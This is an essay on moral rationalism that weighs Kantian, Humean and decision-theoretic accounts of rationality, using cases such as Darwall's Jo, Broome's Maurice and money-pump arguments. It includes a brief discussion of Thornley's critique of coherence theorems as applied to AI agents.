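# What Makes a Mind Rational, and Whether Rationality Settles Moral Judgement

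## What it means to ask whether reason settles morality

Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements are, or follow from, requirements of reason. Immanuel Kant is its most influential defender and David Hume its most influential critic, and their successors still disagree. For example, two people, Ana and Ben, might agree on every non-moral fact, including how much a dog suffers when its owner beats it, what the beating does to the owner, and how the neighbours will react. Neither makes an error of logic, but Ana thinks that cruelty is wrong and Ben does not. The question is whether one of them must be irrational.

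If so, and if the mistake is Ben's, he could in principle discover it by thinking harder, whatever he happens to care about. This is much of the appeal of rationalism. Jurjako (2010) argues against the view in *Moral Rationalism Under Empirical Assessment*, but first grants that a foundation in reason would explain why moral demands are objective and ensure that every rational person can recognise a reason to meet them. If neither of them need be irrational, Ben may still be callous and wrong, but his critics will have to describe his fault as something other than irrationality. Philosophers also dispute which standard a mind must meet to be rational.

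### Kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality concerns forming and revising beliefs, and practical rationality concerns forming intentions, choosing ends and acting. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, favor the view that norms govern both, over the view that only beliefs can be right or wrong and practical reasoning merely turns wants into movements. A thinker weighs reasons for belief, which typically make a proposition more likely to be true, and reasons for action, which make an act worth doing. She can succeed at one and fail at the other. Someone who judges that she should get back to her conference paper, and then reads her mystery novel for another hour, may be right about what she should do. Her failure is practical, and philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will. Ben's fault, if he has one, could be of either kind. He may lack a belief about cruelty that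 he ought to have, or the trouble may lie in what he is prepared to do.

Brunero's *Rationality and Normativity* points out that a second distinction, between structural and substantive rationality, cuts across this one. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences, whatever their content. A student who intends to pass his finals and believes that he must study to pass, but does not intend to study, is structurally irrational. So is a believer whose theological opinions contradict one another. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the normative reasons available to one, which are the considerations that count in favour of a belief or an action. By this standard, some beliefs or ends are faulty in themselves. A man who rejects an election result despite the ballot counts, or who refuses a vaccine although his evidence indicates that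 refusing is the greater medical risk, is substantively irrational, though he may be perfectly consistent.

Observers can detect structural irrationality without taking sides on much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that holding both is irrational. Judging someone substantively irrational requires more, because the critic has to know what evidence the person has and judge what it supports.

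Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that these are two kinds of rationality rather than one kind under two descriptions. Their example is a pair of brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after trying several times, he also believes that he cannot fly. Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs fit the evidence less well than Tom's, but they are coherent, while Tom's are not. It is hard to describe both differences on a single scale of rationality.

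Fogal and Worsnip also use variations on a case from Bernard Williams to ask which reasons a person must respond to in order to be substantively rational. In one, a barman serves a customer petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. The customer has a strong reason not to drink it, but nobody would call him irrational for drinking it. In another, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, but the man still believes it is gin. Drinking it would fit his belief but would be irrational. So the relevant reasons can be neither all the facts, known or unknown, nor whatever the agent happens to believe. Fogal and Worsnip think the best candidate is the reasons that the agent's evidence supplies.

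### Darwall's example

In his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall used the distinction, under other names, to answer an argument about murder. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Jo's practical thinking has gone wrong, quite apart from the horror of the plan.

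One explanation, from a school of thought that was highly popular when Darwall wrote, starts from the claim that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends. It infers that someone who doesn't intend the means fails to respond to her reasons, and therefore that her reasons depend on her ends. But then Jo, merely by setting out to kill Jay violently, gives herself a strong reason to attack him with a cleaver, and anyone can create a reason for an atrocity by planning one. Darwall objects to the inference from irrationality to failing to respond to reasons. If Jo doesn't intend the means to her end, she is incoherent, but nothing follows about what she has reason to do. Coherence alone does not favour taking up the cleaver, because she could also restore coherence by giving up the plan to kill.

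Brunero makes a related point with two characters from Kant. A physician intends to heal a patient, and a poisoner intends to kill a victim. Each knows what he must prepare, but gets distracted and doesn't intend to prepare it. Intuitively, the two men share a defect. The poisoner has a second defect because his end is one he ought not to have. A critic who recognises only substantive failings will miss the defect they share.

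Some philosophers, among them Niko Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, think that an incoherent person always has at least one attitude that his reasons don't support, and that this attitude, rather than the incoherence, is the real fault. The usual counterexample involves an optional end. Brunero imagines that he intends to improve his department's webpage, which nobody requires of him, and rightly believes he must contact technical support at once to do it, but does not intend to contact them. Each attitude looks fine by itself, but the combination still seems irrational. Defenders of this view reply that adopting the end may change one's reasons, or that idle intentions may waste resources, so the question remains open. The dispute makes little difference to Jo's case, because these replies concern ends that were permissible to begin with, and hers was not.

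The example does show that a coherent murderer is conceivable, at least if coherence demands as little as it seems to. Kantians doubt that it demands so little.

### Three claims

"Reason settles morality" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

- **Agreement:** every rational mind with the same information would accept the same moral judgements.
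- **Motivation:** whatever moral judgements a rational mind accepts would move it to act.
- **Reasons:** every rational mind has a normative reason to do what morality requires.

Rationalists who compare morality with mathematics usually have agreement in mind. Michael Smith, whom Jurjako discusses, suggests that we trust mathematics as a rational subject because mathematicians converge, and that convergence in moral practice would give moral judgements the same standing. Smith also defends the motivation claim, which he calls the practicality requirement. It says that, as a conceptual truth, people who make moral judgements have the corresponding motivation, except in cases of weakness of will and similar conditions. If he is right, there could be no rational amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that an act is wrong, has no motivation to avoid it, and shows no rational failing. A sceptic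 who asks "Why be moral?" challenges the reasons claim. As Brunero describes him, this sceptic fully understands what morality requires but wants to know why he should comply.

People can agree about what a standard requires without having any reason to follow it. In another of Brunero's examples, fashion requires that nobody wear socks with sandals, and any two well-informed people will agree that it does. One of them may wear socks with sandals anyway, feel no discomfort, and have no reason at all to change. If morality were like fashion in this respect, Ben would come to agree with Ana about what is wrong and go on acting exactly as before.

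People can be motivated by their moral judgements without agreeing on them. Suppose two cousins in a family feud have the same information and are equally consistent, but one believes he is morally bound to maim a rival and the other believes he is morally bound to make peace. Each sets about doing what he believes he must. Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express desires, plans or sentiments, can readily accept this case. On the simplest version of their view, the judgement already contains the motive, and nothing guarantees that two people's plans will match. The violent cousin's conviction doesn't give him a reason to maim anyone, just as a driver doesn't acquire a reason to speed through a school zone by believing that he ought to. But if reasons depend on what a person wants, the violent cousin may have no reason to make peace either.

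The reasons claim can also be true when the other two are false. The Stanford entry retells John Broome's example of Lois, who is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know this and is not irrational. A moral realist, who thinks that facts about our reasons are independent of our deliberations, could say something similar about a man who grew up where everyone beats animals and nobody questions it. On this view, he has a decisive reason to stop, even though he doesn't accept that beating them is wrong and feels no pull to stop. The realist might also allow that he had no evidence that it was wrong.

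It is less clear whether Ben has this excuse. Lois doesn't know a non-moral fact about her fish, whereas Ben is assumed to know every non-moral fact. He is blameless in the way she is only if moral truths can stay hidden from someone who knows everything else. If they can't, his reasons against cruelty are available to him, and he is substantively irrational to ignore them.

Even if somebody proved instead that cruelty is structurally irrational, and so that Ben is incoherent, Ben could still ask what reason he has to be coherent. Brunero finds that question surprisingly hard to answer. Suppose a man believes he ought to exercise, but his doctor has rightly forbidden it. Forming the intention to exercise would make him more coherent but worse off. It is also hard to believe that coherence is good in itself, on a par with friendship or justice. To establish the reasons claim, anyone using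 this proof would also have to explain why coherence matters.

### Definitions that decide the question in advance

If we define rationality as coherence alone, and understand coherence as Jo's case suggests, the question has an easy answer: Ben is rational as long as he is consistently cruel. But this follows from a choice of words, and a rationalist can give up the word "rational" without losing much. Broome, and T. M. Scanlon in his 1998 work, reserve it for coherence, but they don't deny that people have reasons, or that what a person has most reason to do is an important question. Ana could therefore accept that Ben is "rational" in their sense and still insist that he has decisive reason to leave the dog alone.

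The thin definition has its own problem in the theory of belief, where few philosophers now accept it. It would count Tim, who concludes that he can fly, as a model of rationality on the matter.

At the other extreme, a philosopher might define a rational mind as one that responds correctly to every available reason, including moral reasons. Ben is then irrational by definition, but calling him irrational adds nothing to Ana's original complaint. Ben disputes that cruelty is wrong, and he will dispute the definition on the same grounds.

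The natural remedy is to settle the definition using cases where no moral verdict is at issue, and only then ask what it implies about cruelty. This works fairly well for structural rationality, as Ravi and his taxes suggest, but less well for substantive rationality. Fogal and Worsnip describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could put to better use. They call the intention irrational, and most readers will probably agree. But a philosopher who thinks that reason never condemns what a person wants for its own sake will say that if Talia really wants the count for its own sake, her wanting it is not irrational. This is the same disagreement as the one about Ben, and it will recur in any dispute over which minds a definition should count as rational.

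### What philosophers think

Academic philosophers are divided. In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 of them, most in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. *Survey Results* reports that 888 of those respondents answered a question about practical reason that offered three labels.

| Account of practical reason | Accept or lean towards | Chose this account only |
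|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| Humean | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| Kantian | 18.9% | 15.9% |

A further 21.5 per cent gave some other answer. The shares overlap because respondents could endorse more than one account. Only a sixth of participants were assigned the question, and many of the rest chose to answer it, but the assigned group's answers differ from the overall shares by less than three percentage points on each option. The 2009 survey did not include the question, so the results cannot be compared over time.

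Roughly, Aristotelians tie practical reason to living well as a human being, Humeans to the pursuit of what one already wants, and Kantians to principles that bind any rational agent. About half of the respondents chose the Aristotelian or the Kantian account and no other, and on the usual reading both allow reason to assess a person's ends. That is some evidence that the Humean account is a minority view, though respondents had to decide for themselves what the labels meant. Of 1,429 PhilPapers respondents to the question about moral motivation, 41.0 per cent favoured internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation, and 39.3 per cent favoured externalism, which denies the link. Moral realism had much more support, at 62.1 per cent of 1,719 respondents, so many philosophers evidently believe in moral facts without taking a Kantian view of practical reason.

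The competing positions are more specific than these labels. Coherence theorists hold that a mind is rational if its beliefs fit together and its preferences satisfy certain axioms, whatever the preferences are for. Humeans hold that reason alone does not set or condemn final ends, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Kant and his modern interpreter Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who makes choices is already committed to moral principles. Alan Gewirth and Michael Smith also try to derive moral duties from agency, Gewirth from what every agent must claim for himself and Smith from what fully rational agents would want. Reasons theorists such as Derek Parfit say that some facts count against an act whatever the agent wants, such as the fact that it would cause agony, and that a rational mind responds to these facts. Contractual theorists take morality to consist of terms that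 rational agents with different values would all accept. Finally, some philosophers apply rational standards only to how people form their moral beliefs, and leave open whether Ana and Ben would agree if they both formed theirs properly.

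## Rationality as coherent belief and preference

The coherence view defines a rational mind solely by how its attitudes fit together, whatever their content. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a version of this view in which theoretical reason concerns the coherence of a person's beliefs and practical reason concerns the coherence of her practical attitudes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives exact conditions for both kinds of coherence.

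The definition's main attraction is that it applies to agents with any values. A critic can hold a monk and a hired killer to the same standard without first deciding how either ought to live, just as people who disagree about taxes could all fault Ravi.

Criticism of this sort is also hard to dismiss. A hired killer may not care that murder is wrong, but he does care about his own plans, and decision theorists try to show that incoherence will make him lose things he wants. They usually describe this as choosing a dominated strategy, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defines as a strategy that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. If incoherent agents are liable to choose dominated strategies, what an agent already wants is enough to justify the standard of coherence.

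### Probabilities and Dutch books

Decision theorists represent how strongly someone believes a proposition by a number between 0 and 1, her credence. Coherent credences obey the axioms of probability:

- No proposition has a probability below 0.
- A proposition that must be true has a probability of 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

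Tomorrow it will either rain or not, so the probabilities of rain and no rain have to add up to 1.

Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these numbers and points out that her evidence might permit either credence on its own. If she treats her credences as a guide to fair prices, she will pay £61 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains and £40 for a ticket worth £100 if it doesn't. The tickets cost her £101 in total and exactly one will pay out, so she loses £1 whether or not it rains. If her credences were 0.55 and 0.4 instead, she would sell both tickets to a bookmaker for £95 and then owe him £100, losing £5.

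A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. Thornley states the general result that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if her credences violate the probability axioms. Clara is at fault even if she never meets a bookmaker, because she would pay £101 for two tickets that together guarantee her £100.

A similar argument applies to learning. After an agent learns some evidence, her new probability for a hypothesis should equal her old probability for the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by her old probability for the evidence. Decision theorists call this rule conditionalization, and an agent who follows any other rule is open to a Dutch book made up of bets placed at different times.

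These conditions leave a great deal open. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome, 1999) illustrates this with a valley of optimistic farmers. Everyone knows that a great flood is coming and that the river will ruin either the left side of the valley or the right. Each farmer thinks it will probably ruin the other side. Suppose each starts with a prior, a probability held before seeing the evidence, of 0.9 that her own side will escape. They then find a crack in the left dike, which they all consider twice as likely if the river is going to break to the left. The left-side farmers lower their probability of escaping to 0.82, and the right-side farmers raise theirs to 0.95. They have all updated correctly and are still optimistic. Broome doesn't think any of them need be irrational or ill informed, because the flood is one of a kind and has no objectively correct probability. A long run of shared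 evidence might bring their probabilities together, but a single flood can't provide one.

The farmers also have to decide whether they want the government to build flood defences. If it does, they will all be taxed and all be modestly prosperous. If it doesn't, half of them will be ruined, and the rest will grow rich for lack of competition. Every farmer is confident enough of being among the rich to oppose the defences, although Broome sets up the case so that building them is clearly better.

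### The axioms of expected utility

Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, describe the traditional theory of rational choice as starting from the idea that people act rationally insofar as they act effectively to achieve their ends, given their beliefs. To apply this idea to risky choices, a theorist needs to know how an agent ranks gambles as well as certainties. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version therefore concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms, which hold for any lotteries X, Y and Z:

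- *Completeness.* The agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If she prefers X to Y, then for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Here pX + (1 − p)Z means a chance p of getting X and otherwise Z.
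- *Continuity.* If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Completeness ensures that she can compare all her options, and transitivity ensures that she ranks at least one of them no lower than any other. Independence requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water, because the two tosses differ only in what she gets if she doesn't get water. Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If Dana prefers £200 to £100, and £100 to death, then some risk of death must be small enough that she would take it for the extra £100. People take small risks of death for less when they cross busy roads.

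Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. Such a function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. To find the numbers, a theorist assigns 1 to the agent's best outcome, say an evening at the opera, and 0 to her worst, say an evening at work. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed evening at the cinema and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the opera and a 0.3 chance of work, the cinema has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and unit of the Celsius scale.

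Utility in this sense summarizes what someone prefers. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome points out that economists define one thing as having greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it, and that this implies nothing about what is good for that person. If a woman prefers feeding strangers to feeding herself, feeding strangers has the higher utility, whether or not it is better for her.

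The theorem doesn't show that anybody ought to satisfy the axioms. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, lists the usual arguments that people should. Some philosophers find the axioms plausible in themselves, some give them the same status as laws of logic, and some argue, usually with a money pump, that violating them leads to guaranteed exploitation.

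In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), a character named John prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli. By transitivity, he should prefer tiramisu to cannoli. Suppose he instead prefers cannoli to tiramisu, and will pay £1 to exchange any dessert for one he likes better. He starts with tiramisu. A trader charges him £1 to swap it for cannoli, £1 to swap the cannoli for panna cotta, and £1 to swap the panna cotta for tiramisu. John now has the dessert he started with and £3 less.

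This simple pump works only if John doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows which offers are coming, and that the trading stops as soon as he refuses one. He can see that if he held the panna cotta he would pay to exchange it, so accepting the second offer would leave him with tiramisu and £3 poorer. He would rather keep the cannoli and be £1 poorer, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. By his own preferences, he is better off than when he started. A convincing money pump has to work against an agent who knows every trade in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to provide one for each of the four axioms.

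### Two coherent agents with opposite values

Suppose that Gustafsson succeeds, and that every rational agent satisfies the axioms of probability and expected utility. Ana and Ben are standing by a river where a stranger is drowning. They agree that the stranger has a 0.8 chance of surviving if somebody throws a rope and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Ana gives survival a utility of 1 and drowning a utility of 0. Ben, who is malicious in this version, gives survival 0 and drowning 1.

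| | Throw the rope | Walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the stranger survives | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana's expected utility | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ben's expected utility | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Ana throws the rope and Ben walks away. They assign the same probabilities, which sum to 1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against either of them.

Their preferences pass as well. There are only two outcomes, so any lottery can be described by the stranger's chance of survival. Ana always prefers the higher chance and Ben the lower. Any two chances are either equal or one is higher, so both agents have complete preferences. Their preferences are also transitive, because "higher than" and "lower than" are. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which gives the stranger the higher chance, so both agents satisfy independence.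 If three lotteries give chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, a gamble between the first and last can produce any chance from 0.1 to 0.8, including some above 0.5 and some below it. The same is true of any three different chances, so both agents satisfy continuity.

If any agent satisfies the four axioms, so does an agent with all her preferences reversed, whose utilities are the original ones multiplied by −1. So the axioms give no grounds for favouring a benevolent agent over her exact opposite. They also allow indifference, since someone who gives every outcome the same utility satisfies them trivially.

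The formal standard does constrain what Ben does about the stranger. If all Ben wants is for the man to drown, throwing the rope would be irrational by this definition, because it serves his end worse than withholding it.

### Do exploitation arguments establish the axioms?

Gustafsson concludes that the axioms are requirements of rationality. Thornley criticises his arguments but is mainly concerned with a different claim, common among writers on the risks of artificial intelligence. These writers often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility. They infer that any sufficiently advanced artificial agent will maximise expected utility.

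Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about domination. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only credences. The complete class theorem, which links undominated policies to expected utility, applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money pump arguments, which Thornley says are not theorems because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

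His main target is completeness. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg with the dollar. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete. Picking one when she has to doesn't show whether she is indifferent or has a gap, because she might pick arbitrarily.

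Gustafsson discusses a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested against people with such gaps. The woman starts with the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar. Thornley replies that her preferences don't force her to make both. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down, so once she has given up the egg, she keeps the album.

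Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she knows what is coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy made her choose C over B, although she prefers B, because she had earlier turned down A and B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She could have foreseen that both remaining options would be worse than A, so she would never have turned A down.

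The reply answers this pump well, but it has a drawback. The woman may not swap the album for the egg less a dollar because she gave up the egg to get it, though she could have if the album had been a gift. Her choices now depend on what she turned down earlier, and a defender of completeness may doubt that a fully rational agent would choose this way. The policy also doesn't help John, whose preferences run in a circle. But Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, as he says in a footnote that Thornley cites. If completeness fails, those arguments don't show that John is irrational either, though other arguments might.

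A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and should have considered other ways of establishing the exploitation arguments. The commenter also called the title plainly wrong. The disagreement about the title is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a coherence theorem if the phrase covers any proof that agents with orderly preferences act as if they maximised expected utility. Others have since looked for a result that would answer the objection to the name "coherence theorem". *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, is listed under the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*.

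If Thornley is right, people with preferential gaps can be rational, so more minds count as rational than the four axioms allow. Ben counts as rational either way, because his preferences contain no gaps or circles.

### Maurice and the description of outcomes

Broome worries instead that the axioms may rule out nothing. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) concerns the view that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean holds only this, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including those that violate transitivity. The coherence view is moderate in this sense, and Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

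His example is Maurice, who is choosing between holidays. Offered two options at a time, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences form a circle, like John's, but he has an explanation, which Filipović sets out. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. But staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, and he doesn't want to be a coward.

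Maurice doesn't seem irrational, and the usual defence is to describe his options in more detail. Staying at home as a coward is then a different outcome from staying at home without being one. He ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, so his preferences no longer form a circle. Mamou gives a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, politely takes the small one. Taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange.

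But anybody can use this method. John can say that cannoli chosen over tiramisu is one outcome and cannoli chosen over panna cotta is another. If he describes every dessert by the alternative he would be rejecting, his three choices involve six different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as when someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and John's no longer do, so they can't violate it. The money pump fails too, because the tiramisu he ends up with, chosen over panna cotta, is no longer the outcome he started with. The same redescription works for any set of choices, so every possible chooser would satisfy transitivity, and it would not distinguish rational choosers from irrational ones.

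Broome suggests two remedies, which have nearly the same effect. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but to require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in that way. If John must be indifferent between cannoli chosen over tiramisu and cannoli chosen over panna cotta, and likewise for the other two desserts, his choices again form a circle.

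Both remedies involve judging which differences are worth caring about. A Humean can't make that judgement, because she thinks anyone may prefer anything to anything else, as long as their preferences are consistent with one another. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

James Dreier defended the Humean in 1996. He thinks a critic can show that some choosers are irrational by asking what they themselves care about, without deciding what is worth caring about. Maurice's preferences are rational if he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. They are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they were circular, or had noticed and didn't care. To test this, Dreier would have Maurice compare outcomes that nobody could ever offer him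 together. For example, Maurice could compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If he prefers staying at home in that comparison, he really does distinguish between the two ways of staying at home.

Mamou thinks the test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but she fails the test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home even when the alternative was Rome. Dreier could instead ask her about Rome, where she gets homesick. Mamou objects that testing every such comparison is a lot to ask of an agent who only wants to choose a holiday.

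Filipović's example of Herb, an investor, is harder for Dreier. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only objective is a higher return, yet he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If return is all that matters to him, he doesn't care what else is on offer, and Dreier can call him irrational. But if Herb's hatred is sincere and he cares about acting on it, Dreier has to call him rational. Filipović finds that hard to accept, though it probably wouldn't trouble a committed Humean, who would think Herb just has an odd taste.

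Dreier does show that the axioms are not empty, since a person who has no special feelings about comparisons can still violate them. But an observer can no longer detect the violation by watching choices. John would make the same purchases whether he was confused or had strong feelings about cannoli.

Mamou offers the Humean a different defence. He says decision theory takes a description of the options as given, assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about, and then tests for consistency under that description. Maurice can't claim that both the coarse and the fine description are complete, and choosing between them belongs to a separate theory of representation. This protects the axioms but moves Broome's question to the other theory, where Mamou grants that an argument against Humeans might succeed. Filipović would keep the coarse descriptions and accept that transitivity applies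 to people in some domains and not in others. That solution gives up a standard that holds for every agent in every choice, and having such a standard was much of the reason for defining rationality by form.

Broome's remedy has difficulties too. On Filipović's account, Broome allows a difference to matter when it affects how good an outcome is, and cowardice plausibly does. But suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. Filipović argues that to decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant way, a critic must already know whether Maurice may rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is what the criterion was supposed to decide.

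If Broome is right, form alone isn't enough, and the formal definition needs at least one judgement about what is worth caring about. This is a real concession, but it makes little difference to Ben's case. A stranger's survival obviously differs from his death in a way that can justify a preference. Broome's remedies specify when a person must be indifferent, but not which of two different outcomes he must prefer, so the definition still allows Ben to prefer the drowning.

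The concession would be larger if the list of differences that don't matter included the difference between one's own pain and somebody else's. A rational person would then have to be indifferent, other things being equal, between suffering an injury and letting a stranger suffer it, and much of morality would follow. But nothing in Maurice's case shows that this difference belongs on the list. For transitivity to rule anyone out as irrational, we need only say that rationality forbids John to care which dessert he turned down.

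## The Humean view: reason serves ends it does not choose

Decision theorists don't call Ben's malice irrational because none of their axioms concerns what a person should want. Humeans go further and hold that reason alone can't condemn final ends. If they are right, no standard of rationality could fault a man merely for wanting a stranger to drown. The view takes its name from David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind, including gentle ones such as kindness to children.

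In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reasoning directs our impulses without supplying any. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and buy goods. If he wanted neither, the total wouldn't affect what he did. Reasoning about causes works the same way. Learning that a berry is poisonous won't affect what someone does if he doesn't mind being ill. Hume concludes that reasoning can't hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

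Hume then argues that passions cannot be contrary to reason, because being contrary to reason means misrepresenting something, and passions represent nothing. A belief represents the world and is false if the world is otherwise, but when he is angry, his anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. People do call passions unreasonable when they rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when they lead someone to choose means that won't achieve his end. In both cases, Hume says, the fault lies in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit because he wrongly thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns the truth. But if a man makes no such mistake, he may prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, and neither preference would be contrary to reason.

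Hume also explains why this seems wrong to most people. Some passions, such as benevolence, are so calm that we notice them mainly by their effects, and we mistake them for reason because reasoning is calm too. On his account, Ana's steady concern for the dog is a desire, though it may feel to her like a rational insight.

The claim about representation is too strong, because anger is usually about something and Ana's desire is about the dog. Modern Humeans can repair it with a comparison that Wallace and Kiesewetter use for intentions. A belief is like a sketch of a finished building, which is wrong if it doesn't match the building. An intention is like an architect's blueprint, and if the building doesn't match it, the builders still have work to do. Desires are like blueprints in this respect, so Ana's desire that the dog be safe isn't false when the dog is in danger.

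That supports the claim that final ends cannot be false, but it doesn't yet show that they cannot be irrational. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that fear is irrational when a person feels it towards something she knows to be harmless. If someone is terrified of a moth she knows can't hurt her, Hume cannot trace the irrationality to a false belief. A Humean can say that "irrational" is a loose word here, but then he is assuming that only misrepresentation is contrary to reason, which a rationalist will deny.

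### Moral judgement as a motive

Hume's other argument is about morality itself. It comes in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, from the third book of the *Treatise*, and takes three steps:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason alone.

Hume supports the first step by observing that people often do things because they think them a duty and refrain from others because they think them unjust. He adds that nobody would take such trouble to teach morality if it had no influence.

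These observations would also be true if moral judgements could not motivate people by themselves but most people happened to want to do what is right. Reason could then discover that cruelty is wrong, and the desire to do right would supply the motive. To exclude this possibility, Hume needs moral judgements to move people without help from a separate desire. Many philosophers think that moral judgement and motivation are linked in some such way, but nearly as many rejected the link as accepted it in the PhilPapers survey. The second step is also disputed. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks that judging that there is a reason to do something can produce a new intention, much as judging that there is evidence for something can produce a new belief.

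Hume also challenges his opponents to name the truth that a wicked man has missed. He argues that it can't be an ordinary fact, because nobody thinks a man vicious for mistaking a bitter fruit for a sweet one, or for going the wrong way about getting it. If the error is about right and wrong, there must already be a right and wrong for him to be mistaken about. Hume also denies that the man has overlooked a relation between his act and its object. A sapling that outgrows and destroys its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody condemns the sapling. To the objection that only the child chooses to kill, Hume replies that the choice is just a different cause of the same relation. This reply is less convincing, because the child also knows who his victim is, and knowing is a relation that no tree has to anything.

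Hume's argument is stronger when he turns to what it would take to prove that morality binds "every rational mind". He distinguishes knowing what is virtuous from conforming one's will to it. Even if every rational mind agreed about right and wrong, a rationalist would still have to prove that this knowledge necessarily moves every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. Hume thinks nobody can prove this without observing the minds in question, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

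### Williams and the man who mistreats his wife

Bernard Williams extended this line of thought from motives to normative reasons. *Internal and external reasons* (1979) contrasts two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. A claim about an internal reason is true only if the person could reach a motive to do it by sound deliberation from the motives they already have. A claim about an external reason can be true whatever their motives are. Williams argues that all reasons are internal.

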